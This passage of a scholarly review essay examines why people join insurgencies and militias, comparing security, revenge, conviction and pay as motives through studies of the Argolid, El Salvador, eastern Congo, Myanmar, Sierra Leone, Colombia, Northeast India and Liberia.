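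The figures also leave out 15 local fighters from the regiment who died in December 1944, when the Communists tried to seize Athens. Kalyvas and Kocher exclude them because violence against civilians in the region had subsided by then. This makes sense for a comparison of one period, but a man who joined the rebels also risked having to fight in later battles that he could not foresee. By October the regiment had grown to 3,500 men, many of them recruits or conscripts who had joined after the Germans left, so it is unclear how many men these 15 deaths should be compared with.

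Time at risk also matters, because the civilian figure covers the whole year, while many rebels may have joined partway through it. If the average rebel fought for six months and 4 percent of rebels died, their monthly risk was about twice as high as it appears in the table.

Other problems make the danger to civilians look smaller than it was. Civilians suffered a great deal of violence that did not kill them. The rosters of the prison in Nafplio list more than 1,000 inmates from the same period, and the Germans sent hundreds of people to a concentration camp in Korinthos. The Germans did not take rebels prisoner and shot many of those they captured, so a count of deaths includes most of their violence against rebels but leaves out much of their violence against civilians. The estimate of 13,542 men may also include fighters. Leaving out the 800 fighters would raise the share of civilian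 men killed to 5.1 percent.

The evidence from the Argolid therefore does not show that it was safer to fight than to stay out. But about one in twenty men of military age died as civilians in a single year, so staying at home was also dangerous, and may have been roughly as dangerous as joining. This casts serious doubt on the assumption that people who stay out of an insurgency avoid most of the danger.

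Kalyvas and Kocher also report that most of the civilians killed had done little more than obey whichever side controlled their village, and that people who helped the rebels were in no greater danger than those who did not. They give no death rates for either group, though these would be especially valuable because most people who support a rebellion do so from home.

### The dispute over El Salvador

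Wood rejects protection as a motive mainly because the FMLN could offer little of it. Even in its northern strongholds, it could not stop the air force from bombing, and many civilians left for refugee camps. During the worst years, some people fled from the army alongside guerrilla units, and some of them later became supporters. But many others went home when the danger passed, or took refuge in a city, and gave the rebels no further help.

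Two-thirds of peasants in the areas Wood studied did not actively support the rebels, which also counts against the idea that people joined for security. If staying out had been much more dangerous than joining, we would expect fewer people to have stayed out.

But Kalyvas and Kocher's objection still applies, since Wood never compares the risks of the two groups. Wood does have some evidence that activists were in special danger. The Truth Commission found that the authorities treated any organisation that could promote opposing ideas as a tool of the guerrillas, and leaders of land occupations were particularly vulnerable. This makes it likely that well-known activists ran a greater risk than their neighbours, but it is much weaker evidence about people who secretly left food for the guerrillas.

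Wood compares Salvadoran peasants with the volunteers of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. One young white man from the North wrote in his journal that he had a 2 percent chance of dying if he went. About 1.8 percent of all Salvadorans died in the civil war, so the average Salvadoran ran almost the same risk over the whole war. But the volunteer could avoid nearly all the danger by staying in the North, while a peasant in Usulután could not avoid it by staying out of politics. The comparison shows how brave the volunteers were, but it also supports Kalyvas and Kocher's point that staying out of a civil war is not as safe as staying out of a protest.

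National figures do suggest that taking up arms was dangerous. The best estimate Wood cites is that between 80,000 and 94,000 people died, including 50,000 to 60,000 civilians, so at least 20,000 of the dead were soldiers or guerrillas. The civilian deaths amounted to at most about 1.2 percent of the country's five million people. Fighters would have faced a risk that low only if about a third of the population had borne arms. The average fighter was therefore in more danger than the average civilian, although this may not have been true in the villages that the army attacked.

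The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence against the security account than it appears. It covers people who lived in the contested areas but not those who had fled for good. If the most frightened people left, those who remained would be people who could bear the danger or had nowhere else to go. The army also became more restrained after 1983. Kalyvas and Kocher would expect many people to stay neutral once neutrality became safer, so for the later years the figure is compatible with both accounts.

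The figure is harder for them to explain if it also holds for the early 1980s. Their suggestion that rebels turn away people who want protection applies mainly to fighters. A guerrilla band has little reason to refuse another villager who offers tortillas or information. If helping had made villagers much safer, the FMLN should have had plenty of helpers.

Helpers also gained less safety than fighters. A woman who joined a guerrilla unit left a village that the army might burn, and had armed companions and advance warning of attacks. A woman who supplied the same unit from home could still die if the army attacked her village, and she also risked being reported by an informer. Helping could make her safer only if the guerrillas warned her of raids, helped her escape, or would have punished her for refusing. Wood's evidence suggests that they rarely did any of these things in the areas Wood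 studied.

The security account is therefore more convincing for some fighters than for the people Wood mainly studied. Kalyvas and Kocher quote a Salvadoran insurgent who said that in those days "not to go meant getting killed". That may well have been true for him, but it does not apply to a farmer who stayed in the village and secretly helped the insurgents.

A list of everyone who lived in a few Salvadoran villages in 1980, showing who helped the rebels and who was dead by 1984, would do much to settle the dispute. Friends and relatives could still name many of the dead, but they might disagree about who had helped, since people had good reason to keep it secret.

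### Evidence from Syria

Later research has compared people who made different choices in a war, rather than their death rates. Mironova, Mrie and Whitt surveyed more than 300 people affected by the Syrian civil war, including rebel fighters, civilians who had stayed in the conflict zone and refugees. They found that grievances and ties to their own group helped explain who fought and who fled.

Their study treats flight as a separate choice, which the comparison between joining and staying out leaves out. For Syrians who could reach a border, fleeing may have been the safest course. If so, a fighter may have been safer than a neighbour who stayed at home but still have given up some safety to fight rather than flee. Flight offered less safety in the Argolid, where the Germans and the militias shot most of their victims as they tried to flee.

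The survey cannot show which choice was more dangerous, because it could include only people who were still alive. If half the young men who joined a unit had died, the survivors might still have told interviewers that joining had kept them safe.

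## Do victims of violence join for protection or from anger?

A trader from Pinga, in eastern Congo, saw from a distance the bodies of his father and two of his brothers, with their throats cut, and the gunmen who had killed them. The gunmen belonged to the FDLR, an armed group founded by former Rwandan officers and militiamen involved in the 1994 genocide. The trader ran to a local militia, guided its patrols through country he knew well, and later joined it. *The Forging of a Rebel* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) quotes his story from a telephone interview. He may have joined to punish the killers, or because he thought he would be safer among armed men.

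Goodwin, like Mason and Krane, expects indiscriminate killing to drive people towards rebels who can protect them. Wood expects it to give people a reason to defy the killers. Both accounts predict that victims will join, so a rise in recruitment after an atrocity is no evidence for one over the other.

### How to tell fear from anger

To include anger in the security account's comparison of risks, let a be the value a villager puts on striking back at the attackers or defying them. His gain from joining is then

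s + a − (r₁ − r₀)L

where, as before, r₁ and r₀ are his risks of dying if he joins and if he stays out, L is the value he puts on his life, and s is the net value of everything else about joining.

Suppose that L is 1,000, s is zero, and the risks are 5 percent for fighters and 1 percent for people who stay home. Without anger, a villager would lose 40 by joining. After a massacre, one man believes the risk of staying home has risen to 6 percent, so he gains 10 by joining. Another man thinks the risks have not changed but is angry enough to value revenge at 50, so he also gains 10. Both men enlist, so researchers cannot distinguish the two motives by counting recruits.

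Suppose that the killers leave the following year and the risk of staying home falls back to 1 percent. The frightened man would now do better by 40 if he went home. The angry man still gains 10 by fighting, for as long as his anger lasts. Other differences should also show in what people do:

| Question | If they want safety | If they are angry |
|---|---|---|
| Which group do they join? | The one that protects them best, even if they dislike it | One that fights the people who attacked them |
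| When do they join? | While the danger lasts | Possibly long after it has passed |
| Who joins? | Anyone exposed to the danger | Victims' relatives more than equally exposed neighbours |
| What will they give up? | Income, but not safety | Income, safety or both |

None of these differences is enough on its own to show whether someone joined for protection or from anger. A man whose brother was killed may be both angrier and more frightened than his neighbours, and the group that fights the killers hardest may also offer the best protection.

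### Victims and their neighbours in eastern Congo

Marchais and colleagues compared victims with their neighbours. Between 2012 and 2016, their researchers spent a week in each of 239 villages in the provinces of North and South Kivu. In each sampled household, they spent a day with one man reconstructing his history year by year, including attacks on his household and any time he had spent in an armed group. The 1,537 men reported 296 spells in armed groups, lasting 2.3 years on average. More than three-quarters were in Congolese militias, which usually aimed to fight foreign groups such as the FDLR.

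The main analysis compares the same man before and after a foreign group attacked someone else in his household, allowing for his age, his village and the year. Without such an attack, 1.88 percent of men were in a Congolese militia in a typical year. An attack raised that share by 2.55 percentage points, to about 4.4 percent, and the increase lasted for more than five years. When the attackers had committed sexual violence against the man's wife, the increase was 5.04 points.

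Attacks by Congolese militias did not make men significantly more likely to join a Congolese militia. This suggests that men cared who the attackers were and did not simply want a gun after any violence. But only 95 of the recorded attacks on household members were by Congolese militias, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Comparing attacks on a man's own household with attacks on his neighbours provides a better test. An attack on another household in the village had an effect on joining about 40 percent smaller than an attack on his own, whereas the two effects should have been similar if men joined because an attack had shown that their village was dangerous. An attack elsewhere in the same chiefdom, a district under a traditional ruler, had no significant effect. An attack on the village chief had about as large an effect as one on the man's own family, although it did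 not make the man's house a more likely target.

Victims might still have had more to fear than their neighbours, because foreign groups tended to attack richer households and might have returned to them. But when Marchais and colleagues controlled for wealth and other differences between households, the effect grew, which is good evidence that family ties to the victim mattered in themselves.

Their direct test of the safety motive is much weaker. They reasoned that an attack might make a man more anxious about future attacks, so they accounted for whether he reported more attacks than had taken place. The effect did not change. But a man can be terrified and still count attacks correctly, so they have not ruled out private protection as a motive, although they claim to have.

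The timing is also consistent with either motive. The effect came entirely from years when no government forces were in the village, often several years after the attack. An earlier attack raised the share of men in a militia by about 7 percentage points in those years. Marchais and colleagues conclude that victims kept their wish to fight until there was no army to stop them. But an absent army can't protect anyone either, so the same men may have most needed a militia in those years.

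### What victims would give up

Marchais and colleagues also tried to measure the wish to fight in money. When the price of gold rose, men in gold-mining villages left the militias for the mines. The price would have had to rise by about $24 a gram, nearly doubling the local price, to cancel the effect of one attack. They calculate that this is equivalent to a permanent 18-fold increase in a person's yearly income and suggest that no feasible payment could make up for the attack.

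That conclusion goes too far. The income figure is so large partly because average incomes in Congo were tiny compared with what a gold miner could earn if the price doubled. A doubling was plausible, since the world price of gold more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2012. *Social Origins of Militias* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), a rewritten version of the study, puts the figure at eight times yearly income. Both estimates suggest that it would have taken a large sum to keep victims from joining, but neither shows that no sum would have been enough.

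A planned experiment described by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, would give more direct evidence. Researchers would give cash to randomly chosen Congolese households. Surveyors would visit the villages after recruitment campaigns to see whether the cash made people less likely to join, and would also record who had suffered violence. If the cash kept other men at home but not victims, that would be strong evidence that victims were willing to forgo income.

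Militiamen do not seem to have grown rich. In the 2024 study, their households' assets grew less than those of men who did not join. Poor rewards can also drive fighters away later. In Civil War Paths' *Disappointment and Ex-Combatant Choices in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, more than half of the former fighters interviewed gave lack of a salary, harsh conditions or loss of interest as reasons for leaving, including some who had joined for political ideas or to protect their community.

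### The Outraged Citizens

The 2024 version gives a considerably different account. It focuses on the Raia Mutomboki, or "Outraged Citizens", a militia in South Kivu's Shabunda district. Government forces left much of Shabunda twice, after a 2003 peace agreement and in 2011, when the army withdrew its battalions to reorganise them. Only the second withdrawal made the villages more dangerous.

| | 2003–2005 | 2011–2012 |
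|---|---|---|
| Danger from the FDLR | No significant rise | FDLR attacks reached 30 percent of villages in 2011, from 5 percent in 2009 |
| Rise in the share of men in a village militia | 1.7 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| Men from households the FDLR had attacked | Joined more than their neighbours | Joined no more than their neighbours |

The earlier period comes closest to a case of people joining without any new danger. Nearly all of the increase came from men whose households the FDLR had attacked. Their participation rose about 15 points more than that of other men, which hardly changed. This fits the idea that they were already angry and joined when they had an opportunity. Revenge and coercion by the militia itself were the motives that most clearly distinguished them from other men, but each accounted for only about 4 of the 15 points. The FDLR also remained a danger,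 since the peace agreement did not include it.

In 2011, new danger affected participation far more than past attacks did. Participation rose by about 20 percentage points where the FDLR had appeared in nearby villages, but barely rose elsewhere. Controlling for past attacks or service in the earlier militia made little difference to this result.

At first sight, this is a victory for the security account. But few of the men said they had joined for their own safety. Marchais and colleagues asked 245 members of village militias why they had joined:

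| Main motive given | All members | Members from attacked households | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the community | 60% | 41% | 67% |
| Revenge | 11% | 24% | 7% |
| Private protection | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Social pressure | 9% | 14% | 7% |
| Money | 5% | 2% | 6% |

Members from attacked households were more than three times as likely as other members to mention revenge, but even they mentioned protecting the community more often than revenge.

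Protecting the community is hard to classify as either security or conviction. A man who guards his village also guards his wife and children, but they would still benefit if other men did the guarding. If he wanted only safety, he would therefore be tempted to free ride. If he joins because he thinks he ought to defend his neighbours, he is acting from conviction.

The temptation to free ride may have been weaker in these villages than in a national war. An average village had only about 200 households, so one more guard could make a noticeable difference. Village militias also seemed to reduce sexual violence against local households, especially those with a member in the militia. If men knew this, some who spoke of the community may have been thinking mainly of their own families.

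Village leaders also influenced people's motives. After the army withdrew in 2011, participation rose by about 12 points in villages without a public recruitment meeting and by about 43 points in villages that held one. Almost all the men who joined for status came from villages with meetings, and social pressure was much more common there. Meetings may have been easiest to hold where many men already wanted to fight, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, private calculation about a shared danger does not by itself explain how the militia formed.

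### Anger on other people's behalf

Congolese men also responded, though less strongly, when attackers harmed a neighbour. Costalli and Ruggeri (2015), in *Indignation, Ideologies, and Armed Mobilization*, call this kind of reaction anger when the victim is the person reacting or a close relative, and indignation when the victim is a third party. Wood's term "moral outrage" covers both.

The distinction between revenge and indignation matters because revenge can be purely personal. A man who wants to kill his brother's murderer need not care about other victims or believe that the militia he joins has a just cause. Indignation depends on a shared idea of right and wrong, so it is closer to conviction. Costalli and Ruggeri also think indignation predicts behaviour better than fear does, since frightened people may fight, submit or run away.

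In their theory, indignation makes people stop accepting the existing order, but they do not yet know what to do next. Political organisers then offer an explanation of the injustice and a plan for ending it. Some plans are more useful to a rebellion than others. In wartime Italy, the Christian Democrats had a wide network, but it existed mainly for peaceful mutual help. The Communists had built an underground network to prepare for armed revolution, and some of its members already knew how to organise in secret.

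Costalli and Ruggeri tested the theory on the Italian resistance of 1943–1945, which fought German forces and Italian Fascists. They compared the number of partisan bands across Italian provinces. They then studied two northern provinces, Cuneo and Savona, using records of individual partisans and of people under Fascist police surveillance. In both analyses, more people took up arms where indignation was greater and radical networks were stronger. The results held when they allowed for other explanations of armed mobilisation and for the influence of neighbouring areas. They also interviewed former partisans to see how the process had worked in individual lives.

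This supports the idea that violence against others can move people to fight, but a comparison of places can't show that the indignant people were the ones who joined. Besides ideas, an underground network can offer information, hiding places and experienced comrades, all of which help a recruit stay alive. A frightened man also had good reason to look for the Communists, so the link between radical networks and recruitment is weaker evidence for conviction than the link between indignation and recruitment.

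### Protecting whom?

In Abkhazia, people had to choose sides before they had much wartime violence to avenge. The region was in dispute with Georgia as the Soviet Union broke up, and Georgian forces entered it on 14 August 1992. Shesterinina (2016) studied how Abkhaz men and women responded over the next four days, when hardly anyone knew what was happening.

People turned to national leaders, local authorities, and above all their families and friends for information. Together they worked out who was in danger, and they came to different conclusions. Some thought mainly of their own safety and escaped alone. Others stayed to protect their relatives or their home village. Still others saw a threat to the Abkhaz as a people and went with friends to where the fighting was heaviest, even though the Abkhaz were the weaker side. *Mobilizing in Uncertainty* (Shesterinina 2021) follows their paths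 from these first decisions into the war and its aftermath.

"Protection" therefore covers very different motives. People who flee the fighting want to live. Those who stay to get their children out may also be acting for security, which here includes the family's survival. But a wish for personal safety cannot explain why someone would leave a quiet village to defend strangers in a distant town, since that person has accepted more danger for the sake of a group.

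Their reasons for joining are harder to establish. Friends often decided together, and a young man may have gone to the front because he could not bear to be the one who stayed behind. People also described their choices after the war, when knowing how it had ended and what their community thought of those who had fought may have influenced their accounts. Still, the order of events shows that people can take great risks for others without first losing a relative.

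The survey by Mironova, Mrie and Whitt linked Syrians' decisions to fight or flee to grievances and group ties. This supports the same conclusion, at least for fighters who could have left. A man's decision to fight is much weaker evidence if he could not have crossed the border because he had no money or the road was closed. The most informative cases would be people who had reached safety abroad and came back to enlist.

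### The labour draft and the maquis

The clearest cases of joining for safety involve people fleeing forced service. In February 1943 France's Vichy government began conscripting young men for two years of compulsory labour and sent many of them to Germany. The rural resistance bands, known as the maquis, then grew as young men looked for somewhere to hide.

The timing fits a wish to escape the labor draft better than gradually growing anger at the occupation, which was already more than two years old. The draft was an insult as well as a danger, and might have made some men angry enough to fight. But others escaped it by joining the Milice, a German ally that hunted the Resistance, and their choice did not show anger at the Germans.

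Many of the men who evaded the draft never joined an armed band, but hid on farms or with relatives. The wish to avoid labour service therefore explains why young men left home better than it explains why they took up arms. A man who knew a farmer willing to hide him could be safe without fighting. Without such help, a band in the hills might be the only people willing to feed him, and he had to accept its terms. Some who joined for shelter may have come to believe in the cause and been fighting from conviction by the end.

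### Myanmar from the coup to the draft

Something similar happened in Myanmar, but there the anger came first and the draft later. The army seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters who opposed it. Thousands of young people then left the cities to train with ethnic armed groups or joined new militias called People's Defence Forces (PDFs). There was not yet a draft to escape, and a student who had stayed out of the protests would usually have been safer at home than in a jungle camp, so conviction best explains why many of these early volunteers joined. Protesters whom the police were already looking for also needed to avoid arrest.

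The army began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024. The following month, 41 resistance groups agreed to help people avoid the draft and move to areas the resistance held, according to Karen News' *Resistance Forces Unite Efforts to Aid Evasion of Conscription Law* (2024). Anyone who accepted had a reason unrelated to the coup for entering rebel territory. As in France, though, a person could want shelter without wanting to enlist.

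Some young men chose armed groups that were not at war with the army. In Hpa-an, the capital of Karen State, they joined the Border Guard Force (BGF), which the army had created, and the DKBA, a Karen group that had signed a ceasefire. The Burmese broadcaster DVB reported in *Young People in Hpa-an Are Joining the BGF and DKBA* that so many had joined that substitutes had to be hired to fill the draft. The security account predicts this choice, and anger at the army would not have led them to these groups. The groups may also have offered pay, but pay alone would not explain why the draft made them attractive.

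By 2026, staying at home had become more dangerous for young men. In Kale, a town in north-west Myanmar, soldiers and officials went door to door looking for men aged 18 to 35. They made students still too young to enlist promise to do so later, residents said in Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Intensifies Conscription Drive in Kale*. Radio Free Asia's *Modern day slavery* (2026) has first-hand accounts of young people whom traffickers delivered to the army.

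Many of the army's soldiers now fight because they have no choice. On one battalion's roster from July 2026, 109 of the 152 people sent to the front were conscripts, according to Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops*. A defecting captain supplied the roster, and other battalions may differ. In November, the army was training its thirtieth intake of conscripts. On 25 November, ten men escaped from a high school in Ye-U, where soldiers and militiamen had been holding 22 men for military service while children attended lessons.

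Khin Yi Yi Zaw (2026) reported in *An army of unwilling soldiers* that resistance groups were attracting fewer volunteers, which suggests that fear of the draft was not enough to fill their ranks. This does not refute the security account, because people fleeing a draft will join the resistance only if it can protect them, and in November the army was capturing more resistance bases in northern Mon State. Young men could also leave the country, and every year of war and emigration left fewer of them to recruit.

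The number of volunteers could have fallen even if anger at the coup has not faded. People may hate the army as much as they did in 2021 but no longer think that joining will achieve anything. In Wood's terms, that would weaken their pride in agency more than their defiance. The angriest people may also have joined long ago, leaving at home those who were never angry enough to fight.

Departures from the resistance are just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, state media said that 322 PDF members had recently surrendered. Resistance sources quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Uses Surrender Claims to Mask Forced Conscription and Battlefield Losses* called the claim propaganda. Even a reliable count would need to separate people who joined after the coup from those who joined to escape the draft. If the security account is right about the later recruits, they should be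 the first to leave when the resistance can no longer keep them safe.

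## Do paid recruits and believers differ?

Weinstein's claim that immediate rewards attract less committed people is about individuals, so comparing countries or rebel groups can test it only indirectly. In the summer of 2003, Macartan Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone, which made a more direct test possible. *What the Fighters Say* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2004) reported the first results.

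Sierra Leone's civil war began in 1991, when the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) crossed the border from Liberia. The RUF became notorious for mutilating civilians and trading diamonds. Local militias known as the Civil Defence Forces (CDF) fought the RUF on the government's side. Weinstein's theory suggests that a movement with diamonds would attract people who wanted a share of them.

### Who answered the survey

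The researchers planned to interview 1,000 former fighters and 250 non-fighters in 33 chiefdoms and the area around the capital, but ended up with about 200 non-fighters. Interviewers used the respondent's own language to read out questions with a fixed set of answers, at community centres and at training programmes for demobilised fighters.

To register for those programmes, a fighter had to hand in a weapon or have a commander vouch for him. Humphreys and Weinstein warn that this rule may have shut out many people, especially women and children whom the factions had used as forced labourers or sex slaves. A survey that drew many of its respondents from the programmes probably included too few of these people.

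The study needs people who had not fought as a comparison group. If four-fifths of the RUF's fighters were poor, that is evidence that poverty led people to join only if the share was lower among comparable people who stayed out.

### Similar people in different factions

Members of the RUF and the CDF were very much alike. Most were poor and uneducated, and many had left school before the war because they could not pay the fees or the school had closed. In the survey, the factions did not differ greatly in ethnicity, region, religion or party.

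But the factions recruited in very different ways. Humphreys and Weinstein describe the RUF as "a group of mutual strangers" that recruited largely by force. The CDF grew out of families, friendships and villages, and new members usually joined units where they already knew people.

Fighters on both sides gave political reasons for taking part. RUF members said they wanted to root out corruption and bring down the government, and CDF members said they were defending their communities. Fighters on both sides also had material reasons. The RUF promised its recruits jobs, money and women. During the war, recruits received women, drugs and occasionally something more valuable. The CDF helped its members meet their basic needs and made their families safer.

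These rewards at best covered a fighter's basic needs. Few fighters were directly involved in the diamond trade, and units passed any valuable goods they found to their superiors. Diamonds may have motivated some commanders, but they do not explain why most of the rank and file fought.

Fighters also showed little wish to prolong the war for profit. When the survey described possible peace agreements, they preferred those that put security first over those that offered them greater material gains. This fits poorly with a theory in which an opportunistic rebellion consists of people who joined for loot. It fits better if "immediate reward" can mean a daily meal, since someone who joins to eat has no reason to keep fighting once he can eat at home.

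### Why the rivalry between theories may be artificial

In 2008 the same two researchers published a statistical comparison of the fighters with people who had not fought. They measured grievance by poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation. The selective incentives they examined included offers of money and the belief that one would be safer inside a faction. They treated having friends in the faction as a source of social pressure.

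"Who Fights?", Humphreys and Weinstein's 2008 study of Sierra Leone's civil war, found some support for every theory it tested and concluded that the rivalry between the theories was artificial. Scholars had usually asked which motive explained participation, but a faction can use several recruitment methods at once, and one may strengthen another. A small payment may be more tempting to a man with no income, and if he has a friend in the unit, he is also more likely to believe its promise to protect him.

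Grievances such as poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation made people more likely to join the rebels but, surprisingly, also more likely to join the militias that fought them. Anger at the government can hardly explain why people defended it. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that these conditions may make people readier to use violence in general, or easier for political leaders to manipulate. Another possibility is that poor people had fewer ways to leave.

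The finding weakens a common argument for conviction as a motive, that rebels come from the groups with the most grievances. It weakens Wood's argument much less, because that argument is based on what people said and did rather than on how poor they were.

"Some support for every theory" means only that each kind of motive, or something correlated with it, influenced recruitment somewhere in the war. It cannot show which motive led a particular fighter to join, or whether those who joined for money fought less willingly than those who joined for a cause.

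### Recruits who had no choice

Nearly nine in ten RUF fighters in the survey said that the RUF had abducted them. Conviction and material reward don't explain why these people joined, and security does only in the sense that a captive who refused might have been killed.

Abduction also changes what the statistics mean. Suppose the RUF abducted 90 of every 100 fighters, and 80 percent of those abducted were poor, perhaps because it raided poor villages, while only half of the 10 volunteers were poor. Then 77 of the 100 fighters are poor. If 60 percent of the whole population is poor, poverty would seem to make people more willing to join, even though the volunteers were less likely to be poor than the population as a whole. Figures for the RUF as a whole are mostly evidence of whom it abducted. Figures for the CDF, which recruited far more volunteers, are better evidence of what people wanted.

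Fighters' stated political aims need similarly careful interpretation. An abducted teenager who told an interviewer that the RUF fought corruption may have learned this from his captors. If so, his answer was either a reason he found for staying or a slogan he remembered.

Gates (2017) points out in *Membership matters* that groups relying on forced recruitment keep their members at least as well as groups relying on volunteers, though one would expect abducted fighters to run away at the first chance. In his earlier model, loyalty and the fear of punishment make recruits fight. A group that abducts people can use both, starting with fear and building loyalty through training and shared danger.

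Captives may also have had nowhere else to go. After the war, close to 75 percent of CDF fighters returned to their home communities, but only 34 percent of RUF fighters did. Abductees were less likely to go home than people who said they had volunteered. Humphreys and Weinstein attribute such decisions partly to whether the community was willing to take a fighter back. A captive who expects his village to reject him may stay with a group he does not believe in.

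When fighters are recruited by force, how long they stay therefore doesn't depend on how well the group respects their wishes, so a low desertion rate does not prove commitment. Most of the RUF's fighters, like the boys whom RENAMO took from Marínguè, were neither investors nor consumers.

### Similar money in Colombia

Colombia's paramilitaries paid their fighters wages, while the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) mostly did not, though both drew heavily on the drug trade. The FARC were Marxist guerrillas who fought the state from the 1960s. The paramilitaries were private armies that fought the guerrillas, often in alliance with landowners and soldiers.

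The suspicion that wars are really about theft is an old one in Colombia. *Criminales y rebeldes* (Gutiérrez Sanín, 2004) opens with a story by the Colombian writer Efe Gómez in which the wiser of two mules tells the other that, as a rule, men make wars in order to rob. For some of the paramilitaries' backers, the purpose was closer to guarding property. One demobilised fighter told Human Rights Watch that most of the money came from large farmers, who "paid us as though we were their security guards".

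Gutiérrez Sanín (2008), in *Telling the Difference*, systematically compared the FARC and the paramilitaries. The two had similar finances but drew on different social groups, and they differed in their internal life and in how they behaved towards outsiders. He attributes these differences to the organisational methods that each developed as it grew and struggled to survive. He also rejects the assumption, made in early economic work on civil war, that all non-state armed groups can be treated as strategically identical.

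This is a serious problem for one part of Weinstein's theory. The FARC had money for decades but did not become an army of wage earners. His theory can explain why the FARC did not start out as one, because the group began as a poor peasant movement long before the cocaine boom. The theory is less able to explain why drug money did not later attract enough opportunists to change the FARC's character, as Weinstein thinks happened to the Shining Path in the Upper Huallaga Valley.

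Researchers who interviewed 821 demobilised Colombian fighters found little difference between former paramilitaries and former guerrillas, although the two groups should differ if wages attract a different kind of person. Members of both sides were similarly poor and aggrieved. The best predictor of which side someone had joined was which side was present in his community. This supports Kalyvas's emphasis on control and suggests that many recruits did not compare a wage with a cause, because only one group was recruiting nearby.

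The comparison probably understates how much the two sides differed, because their members left the war in different ways. The guerrillas available for interview had generally deserted one by one and entered a government programme that began in 2002, so the interviews would miss many of the most loyal guerrillas, who were still in the jungle. About 26,000 paramilitaries left together because their leaders had negotiated a settlement, so interviews with them could include both loyal and disloyal members.

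Another survey did find political differences. Former fighters who favoured left-wing ideas, and whose families had supported left-wing parties, were much more likely to have been guerrillas than paramilitaries. The guerrillas' political classes may have shaped the fighters' own ideas, but they could not have shaped their parents' party loyalties. The two findings are compatible, because the presence of an armed group may determine who can join it, and family politics may then influence which of those people do.

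### Who deserts

Desertion is a better test of commitment than a fighter's background, because deserters take some risk in leaving. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015) used a survey of former fighters in Colombia to compare insurgents who stayed loyal, those who left the war and those who joined the paramilitaries.

The clearest support for Weinstein's prediction in the Colombian evidence is that people who said they had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall. But these believers became more likely to demobilise or change sides when their group departed from its own ideas. They were loyal to the cause and served the organisation only as long as it seemed to serve that cause too. A commander who starts trafficking cocaine to fund the revolution may therefore lose some of his best people.

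Commanders could also influence fighters who had joined for economic reasons. Political indoctrination made these fighters less likely to demobilise or to join the paramilitaries, and opportunities for looting made them less likely to defect, presumably because they had to stay to keep looting. The effect of indoctrination is more damaging to Weinstein's theory, since it suggests that groups can turn some consumers into something closer to investors. Kalyvas and Kocher had raised this possibility but had no data to test it.

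Fighters who already had some sympathy for the cause may have paid more attention in political classes, so the difference attributed to the classes may have existed before them. The categories also depend on how people later described their own motives. Even so, the results suggest that a recruit's reason for joining influences his loyalty but does not determine it.

### Danger as a filter

Hanson (2020) argues in *Good Times and Bad Apples* that safety is enough for even a poor rebel group to attract people who care mainly about themselves. When a government leaves rebels alone during a long truce, such a group can offer a soft bed, a warm meal and a few dollars a week. When the government cracks down, only people strongly committed to their community are willing to join.

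Hanson tested this among young men in Northeast India, where several separatist movements were recruiting. The research team surveyed nearly 400 likely recruits in places where rebels looked for members, such as ethnic volunteer organisations, tea shops and illegal drinking spots. In a conjoint experiment, the men considered imaginary rebel groups whose features varied at random and judged which they would be more likely to join.

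Men from the volunteer organisations were willing to join even during open conflict, while those from the other meeting places were willing only when joining required few sacrifices. Hanson's study comes closer to a direct test of Weinstein's claim than the surveys of former fighters do, because Hanson questioned people before they had joined and deliberately varied the conditions. But saying one would join an imaginary group is much easier than joining a real one, and men from a volunteer organisation may have felt obliged to sound brave.

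The argument fits the comparison of risks that Kalyvas and Kocher proposed, but it also shows where Hanson's filter should fail. Take an invented case in which a community-minded man values serving his people at 50 and a self-interested man values the bed and the meals at 10:

| Situation | Cost of the extra danger from joining | Community-minded man | Self-interested man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate crackdown on rebels | 40 | Joins | Stays out |
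| Truce | 5 | Joins | Joins |
| Army kills villagers and rebels alike | 0 | Joins | Joins |

In this example, an accurate crackdown filters out less committed recruits, but indiscriminate killing does not, because it makes staying out unsafe too. A rebel leader may therefore get the most committed recruits when the army targets rebels accurately. Hanson similarly concludes that even counterinsurgency that a government carries out "correctly" can strengthen a rebel group by keeping out low-quality recruits.

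Hanson also interviewed dozens of current and former rebels and civilians about the region's two largest and longest-running movements. During the long truce in Nagaland, Naga rebel groups gained resources and recruits but became undisciplined and split into factions. The truce made life comfortable, but it also ended the daily fighting that had given rival leaders a reason to cooperate. The interviews therefore support Hanson's account of why the groups decayed but don't prove it.

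### An experiment with former fighters in Liberia

Surveys can show that people who mention money behave differently from people who mention a cause, but an experiment can change the financial incentive. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The men had a chance of a place on a programme that provided farming training, counselling and supplies for starting a farm.

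Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted a place were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending less time on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting for pay in a war that had broken out across the border in Côte d'Ivoire. The men did not have to change their political beliefs for this to happen, so their decision whether to fight depended partly on what else they could earn.

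The men who cut back most on illegal and mercenary activities were those who had not received their farm supplies and were expecting cash later instead. In Weinstein's theory, consumers care little about a reward they have to wait for, but these men, who would look like typical consumers to a rebel recruiter, changed their behaviour while they waited. They may have been more patient than the theory assumes, or the money may have been near and certain enough to be worth waiting for. A promise of land after four years of war is much less certain. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the main experiment, which was designed to test the programme as a whole.

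The study provides no evidence about believers, and it measured interest in a foreign war more than actual fighting. But it shows that material reward can change behaviour among men with experience of war, and that a modest, steady income may be enough. In eastern Congo, by contrast, keeping victims of an attack out of a militia seemed to take a very large sum. Men looking for paid work and men with a family member to avenge may respond to money very differently.

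### Choosing recruits by reputation

Like the NRA in Uganda, the CDF could choose recruits through people who already knew them. Chiefs and elders commonly vouched for recruits to the Kamajors, the traditional hunters who made up much of the force. A young man who joined his cousins' unit served with people who knew whether he stole or ran from fights. The RUF knew much less about the strangers it abducted.

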